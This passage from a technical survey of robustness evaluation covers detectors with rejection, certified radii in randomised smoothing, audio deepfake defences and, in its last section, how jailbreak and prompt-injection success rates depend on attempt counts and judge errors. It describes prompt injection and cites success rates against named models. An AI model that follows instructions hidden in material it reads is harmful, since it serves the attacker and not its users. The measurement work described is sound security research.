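The joint score counts an image only if the system accepts the clean version and labels it correctly, and never accepts a perturbed version with a wrong label. The random detector now lowers the score from 50%, for the classifier alone, to 35%. It loses 25 of the 50 robust images by rejecting their clean versions. It gains about 10 of the 40 images that the classifier gets right only without an attack, by accepting the clean version and rejecting the attacked one.

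This measure still never counts rejecting a perturbed image as an error, however small the perturbation. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this can raise reported accuracy. It tests CCAT, the method of Stutz and colleagues, which trains a model to have low confidence in perturbed images so that a confidence threshold rejects them. The table gives CCAT's joint accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.4, first with no rejections of perturbed images counted as errors, then with rejections counted as errors when the perturbation is at most 0.02 (about five brightness steps).

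| Defence | All such rejections free | Rejections up to 0.02 counted |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CCAT | 75.5% | 0.6% |
| CPR | 90.4% | 90.3% |

CPR is Chen and colleagues' own method, which rejects an image if a small further change would alter its label. CCAT's large lead over adversarial training almost disappears in the last column. Whether that is fair depends on how harmful a rejection is. An attacker has to search for the tiny worst-case changes used in this test, so ordinary camera noise might rarely cause a rejection. But someone could use such changes to stop a self-driving car from reading speed-limit signs. Chen and colleagues recommend plotting joint accuracy against the size of perturbation below which rejections count as errors. Tramèr's measure is at one end of that curve, and ordinary robust accuracy, which counts every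 rejection as an error, is at the other.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr proved that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2, with at least the same score. Take a detector that is robust at 8/255. The new classifier receives an image that an attacker may have moved by up to 4/255, and works as follows:

1. It runs the detector. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier outputs the detector's label.
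2. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches everything within 4/255 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and outputs that image's label.
3. If no such image exists, the classifier guesses.

Suppose the detector is robust on the original image. The search must then succeed, because the original lies within 4/255 of the received image and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original. Within that distance, the detector accepts only images that the classifier labels correctly, so the classifier's answer is right.

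This classifier is impractical because checking every image within 4/255 is intractable for a neural network. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits today's robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A detector result that implies a far better classifier than any known one therefore deserves suspicion, although nobody has proved that such a classifier is impossible with unlimited computation.

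Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be converted into a detector robust at ε. The conversion again requires an impractical search, and the detector's clean accuracy may be only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

### The audit of fourteen detectors

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he added the false-alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the clean error to get an upper limit on the joint error. For one CIFAR-10 detector these were 20%, 19% and 5%, so the joint error was at most 44% and the joint accuracy at least 56%. He could not use papers that reported only an area under the curve, because that number doesn't determine the error rates at any threshold.

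The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best one available for comparison. The table shows four of the claims.

| Dataset, norm and ε | Detector's claimed joint accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, maximum, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, maximum, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
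| ImageNet, maximum, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. This fits most of the 12, but three exceed the comparison figures by seven points or less. Some comparison figures may also be low because the classifiers behind them were built for smaller budgets. A budget of 1.45 (half of 2.9), for example, is nearly three times the usual Euclidean budget on CIFAR-10. But adding up the error rates counts some images twice, so the claims made for many detectors were stronger than the table shows.

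Most of these papers had not tested adaptive attacks, which can greatly affect the results. *Learning to Verify* (2026) reports that an image detector's AUC under adaptive attack was 81.66% if its training included such attacks and 0.98% if it didn't. One of the audited detectors was tested against adaptive attacks, on MNIST at a Euclidean budget of 8.9. But that budget exceeds the average distance from an image of a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace the original image with one of a different digit.

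Certified results, which don't depend on the strength of an attack, closely match the factor of two. The best certified classifier Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% joint accuracy at 8/255.

### Detection before purification in audio

A detector can also select inputs for cleaning instead of rejecting them. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) does this for images, with a first check that flags 5% of clean inputs for further processing. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, October 2026) applies the idea to fake speech that an attacker has altered slightly to pass as genuine.

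The DGAP defence purifies each recording lightly and measures how far the deepfake detector's "genuine" score falls. If the fall exceeds a threshold, called the gate, DGAP purifies the recording strongly before the detector decides. Otherwise the recording passes unchanged. A false alarm at the gate therefore uses extra computing time and may distort the recording somewhat, but DGAP does not discard it.

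Kayhan and Yan report a clean equal error rate, from 600 genuine and 600 fake recordings, and an attacked one, in which altered versions replace the fakes. They combine the two as

$$y=\text{EER}_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,\text{EER}_{\text{adv}},\qquad \lambda=1$$

The table gives this sum, in percentage points, for the deepfake detector AASIST. The middle column is an average over three attacks made without knowledge of the defence. The last column comes from an adaptive attack on a smaller test set. Quantisation rounds the audio to coarser values, and DiffPure purifies every recording equally.

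| Defence | Defence unknown: clean + attacked = y | Defence known: clean + attacked = y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 + 52.61 = 53.78 | 0.00 + 64.17 = 64.17 |
| Quantisation | 4.08 + 5.50 = 9.58 | 3.33 + 16.67 = 20.00 |
| DiffPure | 4.11 + 8.45 = 12.56 | 2.50 + 26.67 = 29.17 |
| DGAP | 1.83 + 3.78 = 5.61 | 0.00 + 25.00 = 25.00 |

The objective y is the sum of two error rates, each measured at its own best threshold, and a deployed detector with a single threshold may achieve neither. The error rate under attack can also understate how severe the attack is. Against another detector, RawGAT-ST, with no defence, one attack got 97.9% of fakes accepted at the original threshold, but the equal error rate was only 20.70%. A second attack got 73.2% accepted but produced a slightly higher equal error rate, 21.04%.

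The gate's threshold is the average fall in score on clean recordings plus γ standard deviations. Lowering γ flags more attacks but also purifies more clean recordings, which can erase the traces of synthesis that the detector needs. Kayhan and Yan chose γ and the purification strengths to minimise y on separate recordings, using the same three kinds of attack as in the main test.

The resulting gates flagged at least 90% of attacked recordings, but their false-alarm rates were 2.1% for RawGAT-ST, 5.1% for AASIST and 23.9% for a third detector, Res-TSSDNet. A system that rejected 23.9% of clean recordings would be hard to use. This defence purifies flagged recordings instead, and the clean equal error rate rose only from 2.17% to 2.83%, although strong purification took 24 seconds per flagged recording.

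Under the adaptive attack, the gate flagged only about a third of attacked recordings for AASIST and RawGAT-ST, while its false-alarm rate stayed near 5%. DGAP lost its lead on AASIST to quantisation, which was five points ahead. DGAP would still lead there with any λ below 0.4, which might suit a service that is rarely attacked. On RawGAT-ST, DGAP led with 14.17 against 15.83 for the next-best defence, a difference of about two recordings.

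The adaptive results are probably optimistic. The attack approximated its gradients in the same way as the weakest attack that Kassis and colleagues tried on DiffPure, and Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that a longer attack might do more damage. The test also used only 120 genuine recordings, which is too few to measure performance at 1% false alarms because a single false alarm is already a rate of 0.83%.

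## Average certified radius in randomised smoothing

A certified defence removes doubt about whether a stronger attack would have succeeded, but evaluators still have to summarise thousands of certified radii, one per test input. Many papers on randomised smoothing report the average radius, but a classifier that predicts the same class for every input can score higher on this metric than one that classifies every input correctly.

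### From noisy copies to a certificate

Randomised smoothing labels an input by a vote over many noisy copies, much like the majority vote over purification runs but with a proof. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, which is normally distributed, and $p$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label. If $p$ is above ½, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

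can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies. It equals 0 at $p=0.5$, 1.28 at 0.9 and 2.33 at 0.99. With σ = 0.25 (64 brightness steps), an image with $p=0.99$ has a certified radius of 0.58, slightly more than the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

The formula is easiest to see with a straight decision boundary at distance $R$ from the input. A noisy copy crosses the boundary only if the noise moves it more than $R$ in that direction, so the share of copies that stay on the right side is $p=\Phi(R/\sigma)$. Solving for $R$ gives $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. For boundaries of other shapes, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use the fact that $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most the distance the input moves. This value is $R$ at the original input, so it stays above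 zero for any perturbation shorter than $R$. The probability $p$ therefore stays above ½, and the label remains the most likely.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so evaluators estimate it:

1. They classify a small batch of noisy copies, often 100, to find the likely top label.
2. They classify $N$ new copies and count how many get that label.
3. They calculate a lower confidence bound on $p$ from the count.
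4. If the bound is above ½, they put it into the formula in place of $p$. Otherwise, the system abstains.

The error rate, α, is usually 0.001, so each input has at most a 0.1% chance that the true $p$ is below the bound. Among 10,000 certified images, at most about ten radii should therefore be too large. More copies give a tighter bound but take a lot of computing. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

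Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. The average certified radius is

$$\text{ACR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{input }i\text{ is labelled correctly}]$$

where $R_i$ is the certified radius of input $i$, and abstentions count as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it shares the weakness of the area under a robustness curve.

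### How the number of copies changes the ranking

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using two classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes. The noise has σ = 1, and α is 0.001. The first classifier always predicts the same class. The second correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of each input, so after smoothing it classifies every input correctly.

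For the constant classifier, all $N$ copies always agree. If the true probability were $p$, the chance of complete agreement would be $p^N$, and setting this equal to 0.001 gives a lower bound of $0.001^{1/N}$. With 50 copies the bound is 0.871, which certifies a radius of 1.13. The classifier is right on half of the inputs, so its average radius is 0.565. For the second classifier, 45 correct copies out of 50 give a lower bound of 0.707 and a radius of 0.544 on every input.

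| Copies per input | Constant classifier: bound on $p$ | Constant classifier: average radius | 90% classifier: bound on $p$ | 90% classifier: average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.871 | 0.565 | 0.707 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.750 | 0.775 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.966 | 0.913 | 0.818 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 | 0.897 | 1.26 |

The constant classifier scores higher than the 90% classifier with 50 copies, lower with 100, and higher again with 200. The bound for the 90% classifier can only approach 0.9, so its radius cannot exceed 1.28, while the constant classifier's radius keeps growing as the evaluator adds copies.

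These figures assume that exactly 90% of the copies are classified correctly for every input. In a real test the count would vary, which would raise the second classifier's average slightly and put the second reversal somewhere between 200 and 300 copies. The conclusion at the customary 100,000 copies would not change.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a constant classifier can reach any average certified radius, given enough noisy copies of each image. This matters less in practice because a high average requires so many copies. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, a constant classifier with σ = 1 and 100,000 copies per image averages about 0.38, below the 0.534 of the weakest trained model in their comparison. Matching their best model, at 0.844, would take more than 10¹⁷ copies per image.

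### Why easy inputs dominate the average

With 100,000 noisy copies and σ = 1, raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 corrects the label on 9 copies in every 1,000 and increases the certified radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.76 also adds 0.7, but requires correcting the label on 760 copies in every 1,000.

Two features of the formula cause this. First, an input with $p$ below 0.5 gets no radius, so raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 adds nothing to the average. Second, above 0.5 the radius rises more and more steeply with $p$. A small increase in $p$ raises the radius by about 6σ times that increase at $p = 0.9$, 38σ times at 0.99 and 300σ times at 0.999.

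The steepness is mathematically correct. For a straight boundary, an image with $p=0.999$ is about a third further from the boundary than one with $p=0.99$. But the average gives the same credit for raising an already secure image's radius from 2.3 to 3.0 as for certifying a previously misclassified image to 0.7. The two improvements would be equally valuable in few applications. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition model that has a high average but never learns some difficult faces.

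Although the average certified radius steeply rewards gains on easy inputs, developers don't necessarily pursue them, since raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 may be hard. Training methods also don't optimise the average directly, because it is calculated by counting noisy copies and has no usable gradient. Sun and colleagues therefore examined how the methods affect real models.

### Accuracy gained and lost on CIFAR-10

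The simplest training method, Gaussian training, differs from ordinary training only in adding noise to the images. Later methods add further steps, such as searching for especially harmful noise (SmoothAdv) or treating easy and hard images differently (CAT-RS). Sun and colleagues compared five of these later methods with Gaussian training at three noise levels. At every level, all five had a higher average certified radius but lower accuracy at radius zero, by 2.6 to 12 percentage points. They misclassified images that the smoothed classifier had only just labelled correctly under Gaussian training.

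They also measured how strongly each image affected the model's parameters during training, counting images with $p$ above ½ as easy. In Gaussian training, an easy image had 0.45 times the effect of a hard one. This ratio was between 0.78 and 1.00 for three later methods, and 4.28 for CAT-RS, which had the highest average certified radius of the published methods.

They then built a training method that explicitly favours easy images. Part-way through training, it discards images whose $p$ is below 0.4 or 0.5. It samples the remaining images more often if they have a larger certified radius, and it replaces harmless noise with noise that fools the model. The table shows results at σ = 0.5.

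| Training | Average radius | Accuracy at 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Discarding, resampling and harmful noise | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |
| Discarding alone | 0.627 | 68.4% | 49.5% | 29.0% | 13.0% |

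The full method had the highest average certified radius at all three noise levels. Its lead is clear only at σ = 1, where it scored 0.844 against 0.815 for CAT-RS. At σ = 0.25 the published lead is 0.564 to 0.562, but the method averaged 0.561 over three repeated runs. On ImageNet it did not lead, though it achieved 85% to 97% of the best published method's improvement over Gaussian training.

Discarding hard images did less harm than the argument implies. At σ = 0.5, it removed a fifth of the training set, but on its own it lowered accuracy at radius zero by only 0.3 percentage points and improved accuracy at every larger radius in the table. Adding it to the other two steps raised accuracy at radius zero from 56.1% to 59.3%. The losses at this noise level seem to come mainly from the harmful noise. At σ = 1, where the method discards 42% of the images, discarding alone lowered accuracy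 at radius zero by 4.7 points.

It is also unclear how far the average caused the trade-off. SmoothAdv gave up accuracy at radius zero for accuracy at larger radii in 2019, and Sun and colleagues date the first use of the average to 2020. Developers may simply have wanted larger certificates. But the average made it easier to present the trade-off as an overall improvement, and the survey by Sun and colleagues suggests that this happened often. Of the 13 papers they found that proposed general smoothing methods at leading conferences between 2020 and 2024, ten customised the model and claimed the best results to date. Eight of those ten reported the average, and seven had no other basis for the claim, meaning that they did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

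Sun and colleagues say plainly that the field has made progress, and at radius 1.0 CAT-RS certifies 38.5% of images, compared with 23.7% for Gaussian training. CAT-RS is the better choice for someone who needs large radii, and Gaussian training for someone who mainly needs correct answers, but their average certified radii (0.757 and 0.562) don't show this.

### Certified accuracy at several radii

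When all models use the same number of copies and the same α, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at a range of radii. They also suggest giving the best result over all noise levels (σ) at each radius, because no single σ suits every radius. Results for their own method show why the average certified radius can't be used to choose σ. As σ goes from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1, the average rises from 0.564 to 0.760 to 0.844, but accuracy at the usual budget of 0.5 falls from 59.3% to 49.6% to 36.5%.

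Taking the best result at each radius can overstate a method's performance, though, because a deployed system has to use one way of choosing σ. The results in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* show by how much. The method starts from an existing CIFAR-10 classifier that removes the noise with a diffusion model before labelling the image. A second smoothed model picks σ for each image, and the final certified radius is the smaller of the radii for the label and for the choice of σ. The table gives certified accuracy with 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

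| Noise level | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 49.5% | 28.6% | 0% |
| σ = 1 | 32.2% | 19.3% | 4.9% |
| Best σ at each radius | 57.0% | 28.6% | 4.9% |
| σ chosen for each image | 41.3% | 19.9% | 3.5% |

The fourth row lists 57.0% of images certified at a radius of 0.5 and 4.9% at 2.0, but no single system in the table achieves both. Further training of the classifier raised the results in the last row to 45.3% at 0.5 and 6.7% at 2.0. The row of best results is useful for judging what a training method can do at a radius chosen in advance, but anyone choosing a system to deploy needs the separate rows.

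The zeros at radius 1.0 for σ = 0.25 occur because the test uses too few noisy copies of each image to certify any image there, however good the model. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound on $p$ certifies a radius of at most 3.2σ, which is 0.80. With 100,000 copies, the limit is 3.8σ, or 0.95.

### The distribution of p

When the number of copies varies, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of $p$ over the test set, estimated with about 100,000 copies per image. This distribution gives the share of images whose $p$ is at least any given value, so readers can calculate certified accuracy for other settings without running the model again.

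For example, suppose a developer with a small device can run only 100 copies per image, accepts α = 0.01, and wants a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1. An image then needs a $p$ of about 0.81. In the distribution for Sun and colleagues' model, 31.6% of images reach this, so that is the expected certified accuracy. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, a $p$ of about 0.70 is enough, and certified accuracy is 36.5%.

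At a fixed σ, the distribution of $p$ holds the same information as a full curve of certified accuracy, and Sun and colleagues show how to convert one into the other. The distribution has the advantage of separating the model from the sampling budget. However, it isn't useful for comparing noise levels, because $p=0.9$ gives a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 1.28 at σ = 1.

It also won't produce a complete ranking, because the models differ in what they are good at. One model is better than another under every sampling budget only if its share is at least as high at every $p$ from 0.5 to 1. Among the seven training methods at σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues name only CAT-RS over SmoothMix as meeting this condition. Gaussian training is best for $p$ between 0.5 and about 0.65 at all three noise levels, so no later method is better than it under every budget.

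### Use of the average since the critique

There appears to be no published defence of the average against these arguments, and papers have continued to use it. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, apply smoothing to LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures. They add noise to the picture but not the text, and have a second model label each answer harmful or harmless. With 100 noisy copies instead of 10,000, the average radius fell by about half, while certified accuracy fell by only about 15%. This is consistent with the largest possible radius, which is 1.5σ with 100 copies and 3.2σ with 10,000. The easiest inputs lose the most radius when there are fewer copies, and they contribute much of the average. Averages from papers that use different numbers of noisy copies are therefore not comparable, even at the same σ.

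Other recent papers show more of the curve. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines several smoothed networks and reports certified accuracy at up to nine radii. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, one version of the method has higher certified accuracy than another at radius 0.5 (51% against 49%) but lower at 0.75 (31% against 36%). *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports the share of inputs with any positive radius and the share that are correct beyond each of several radii. By contrast, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) measures certified accuracy for smoothing at a single radius, 0.25. This avoids the bias towards easy inputs but brings back the problem of relying on a single threshold.

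### Whether the certificates still hold

The objections to average certified radius do not invalidate the individual certificates. A radius computed by a correct procedure holds, subject to the stated error rate, whether the model was trained with Gaussian noise or by a method that discarded half its training images.

A certified radius is a guarantee only if the procedure is correct, and a surprising average can be a sign that it wasn't. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares three image classifiers and treats a larger mean radius as a stronger guarantee. It reports using σ = 0.25 and 64 noisy copies. Even if all 64 received the same label, the usual lower bound would certify a radius of at most 0.32, yet the reported means run from 0.46 to 1.18. The paper's formulas use the raw share of votes, whereas the standard procedure uses a lower bound on that share, which probably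 explains the excess. If so, these radii are estimates without a guarantee.

Their certified accuracies don't give a clear ranking either. On photographs of street numbers, the model with the largest mean radius trails by 0.3 points at a radius of 2/255 and leads by 0.1 points at 8/255. These radii are common budgets in the maximum norm, but the certificates use the Euclidean norm, in which 8/255, or about 0.03, is small. The comparison includes none of the larger radii at which smoothing papers usually report results.

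A zero radius can also understate what a proof could show. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, discuss a version of the formula that uses the probabilities of the two most common labels, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

If the top label has a probability of 0.45 and the runner-up 0.10, the two-label version certifies a radius of 0.58σ before any allowance for sampling error, whereas the standard procedure abstains and the image counts as a failure in every measure discussed above. The two-label version needs bounds that hold for several labels at once. Delattre and colleagues report that some earlier work divided the permitted error between the labels incorrectly, so the confidence level stated in that work isn't assured.

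*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, a 2025 conference paper, argues that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can create security risks by raising their expectations.

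## Attack success rates for language models

Evaluators of language-model safeguards choose how many attempts the attacker gets, which harmful requests to test, and which judge decides whether a response counts as a success. Each of these choices can change the attack success rate as much as the perturbation budget ε changes robust accuracy. Tests of these safeguards have no perturbation budget or radius, because an attacker can write any prompt.

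In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) build their threat model from a precise rule for what counts as undesirable behaviour, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack. An attack success rate estimates a probability that depends on all three. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own probability accurately. Otherwise, they argue, the comparison is like comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

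The name "attack success rate" is also slightly misleading, because the denominator is usually the number of requests, not the number of attacks. A request usually counts as a success if any attempt at it works.

### The number of attempts

Suppose each response to a request has a probability $p$ of counting as a success, independently of the others. The probability of at least one success in $K$ responses is

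$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p=0.01$ and $K=392$, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The formula is the complement of worst-of-N robustness for a purifier.

Huang and colleagues (2023) tested two jailbreak methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 0.89 for their own and 0.31 for an established one. For their own method, they collected 392 responses to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising, and gave that one to the judge. For the established method, they collected a single response to each request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the two rates measure different things, so they can't show which method is more effective. The established method had produced 500 candidate prompts for each request, but the test used only the last. Trying 392 of them would have been a fairer comparison.

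However, the increase from 1% to 98% applies to a single request. As with purification runs, the effect on the average depends on whether the successes are spread across all requests or concentrated in a few.

Huang and colleagues concluded that some sampling settings make the model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request at each setting. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success rose as the settings became more random, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of none. Most of the effect that Huang and colleagues reported therefore seems to come from combining randomness with many attempts.

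Any new attack that gets many attempts should have to beat simply repeating the original request. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this baseline on 160 requests from Chu and colleagues (2024), sending each one unmodified to Llama 2 7B Chat and collecting 50 responses. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% (±4 points) with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60% on this model.

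The 83% probably exaggerates how often the model gave harmful help. Judge errors accumulate over attempts. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless responses, with independent errors, would flag at least one of 50 responses for 64% of requests, even if the model never gave real help. Some of the 160 requests are also not harmful, as Chouldechova and colleagues themselves show. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. The result is still a good reason to demand a repetition baseline.

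Papers also disagree about how to combine results from several versions of a prompt. Suppose an evaluator has ten requests and five versions of the prompt, and each version works on a different pair of requests. The best single version succeeds on 20% of requests, while choosing the best version for each request gives 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found both rules called "Top-1". The best single version also looks better than it is if the evaluator picks it on the same requests used for the final score, because some of its lead may be luck.

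### Developers' results at several attempt counts

A few developers now publish attack success rates for more than one number of attempts. The clearest examples concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an Anthropic model on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports figures for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, from its *System Card* (2026), in which Anthropic describes its tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers two more models on another Gray Swan test.

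| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |

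Opus 4.5 fails 4.7% of the time when an attacker gets one attempt and 63% of the time when the attacker gets 100. The second figure can't be calculated from the first, so evaluators have to measure it by making 100 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would reach 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate is close to this after ten attempts but far lower after 100, presumably because some of the attacker's goals are much harder to achieve than others.

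The attack success rate depends as much on the setting as on the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in the coding environment, so a developer who published only that result could report perfect robustness for a model that failed most of the time elsewhere. A reported rate of zero should also come with the sample size. The Decoder reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, a true rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with this result.

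These attack success rates can rarely be compared between companies. VentureBeat compared safety documents when Opus 4.8 was current and found that only Anthropic showed how the success rate of prompt injection rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta did not report how repeated attempts affected their models.

### How judge errors enter the score

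Human readers can't label every response in a large test, so most evaluators use a language model or a trained classifier as the judge. Let α be the true attack success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. With one response per request, real successes contribute TPR·α to the score and failed attacks contribute FPR·(1 − α), so

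$$E[\text{score}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show that two equally safe systems can get different scores from the same judge. Both systems have a true attack success rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but their expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60. The table gives error rates that produce these scores for 1,000 responses from each system.

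| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 500 | 500 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes counted | 380 | 450 |
| Failed attacks counted | 80 | 150 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |

On system A, the judge misses 120 successful attacks and counts 80 failed ones as successes, so the reported attack success rate is too low. On system B, it misses 50 successful attacks and counts 150 failed ones as successes, so the rate is too high. Because the judge makes 200 errors on each system, reporting its overall accuracy, even separately for each system, would not reveal that the two rates are biased in opposite directions.

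Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), whose judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, reversing the order.

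A judge's error rate can differ between attacks as well as between models. Some attacks make a model produce garbled or invented answers, which common judges tend to flag as harmful. Such an attack can score higher than another that extracts the same amount of real help.

### Correcting a score for known error rates

If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{score}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

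For system A, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5, and for B (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. In practice, evaluators have to estimate both error rates from human-labelled responses.

Correcting the score with error rates estimated from human labels adds uncertainty. Suppose people label 100 real successes and 100 failed attacks from system A, and the judge's error rates on them match the table exactly. The uncorrected score from 1,000 responses has a 95% interval of about 3 points either side of 46%, which excludes the true value of 50%. The corrected score is right on average, but its interval is about 10 points either side of 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows how to calculate such an interval, and how to divide the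 labelling between successes and failures to narrow it.

The correction is of little use when the judge is poor. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it requires the TPR to exceed the FPR. The smaller the gap between the two, the more the correction magnifies every error. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, a score of 0.50 corresponds to a true rate of 50%, and a score of 0.52 to 70%.

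*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that evaluators can reuse one set of error rates for several models only if the judge errs equally often on all of them. The judge's error rates differ between systems A and B. Correcting B's score with A's rates gives (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 73%, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected 60%.

The same paper describes an alternative, PPI++, that starts from human labels on a sample of the tested model's own responses. Suppose people count 50% of the sample as successes, while the judge counts 46% of the sample and 48% of the full test. Adding the 2-point difference between the judge's two figures to the human figure would give 52%. PPI++ instead adds a fraction of that difference, chosen to reduce the uncertainty. This avoids using error rates from another model, but people have to label responses from every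 model tested.

Neither correction can be applied unchanged when an attack counts as successful if any one of many attempts works. With more attempts, the judge is more likely to flag at least one response to a request even when none is harmful. To correct for this, evaluators would need people to read the flagged responses for a sample of requests.

### Whether current judges are good enough

Two 2026 studies give very different impressions of how reliable these judges are. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. Five of them rely on a general language model, and Mu gave all five the same one so that differences would come from the judging method. The sixth, HarmBench, is a classifier trained for the task.

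JADES splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It did best on both sets, agreeing with people on 92.3% of 400 responses in one and 95.2% of 330 in the other, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. HarmBench agreed with people on 88.3% of the first set. The JADES team also created that set, which may have favoured JADES, but JADES also led on the second.

High accuracy is easy to reach on the second set. People counted only 73 of its 330 responses as successes, so a judge that always answered "failed" would be 78% accurate. JailbreakBench, which asks a language model for a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate. Its published precision and F1 score imply that it flagged about 85 responses as successes, including 30 that were not, and missed 18 real successes. Because these errors partly cancel, it would report an attack success rate of 26%, when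 the true rate was 22%. With another mix of responses, the same error rates could produce a much larger discrepancy.

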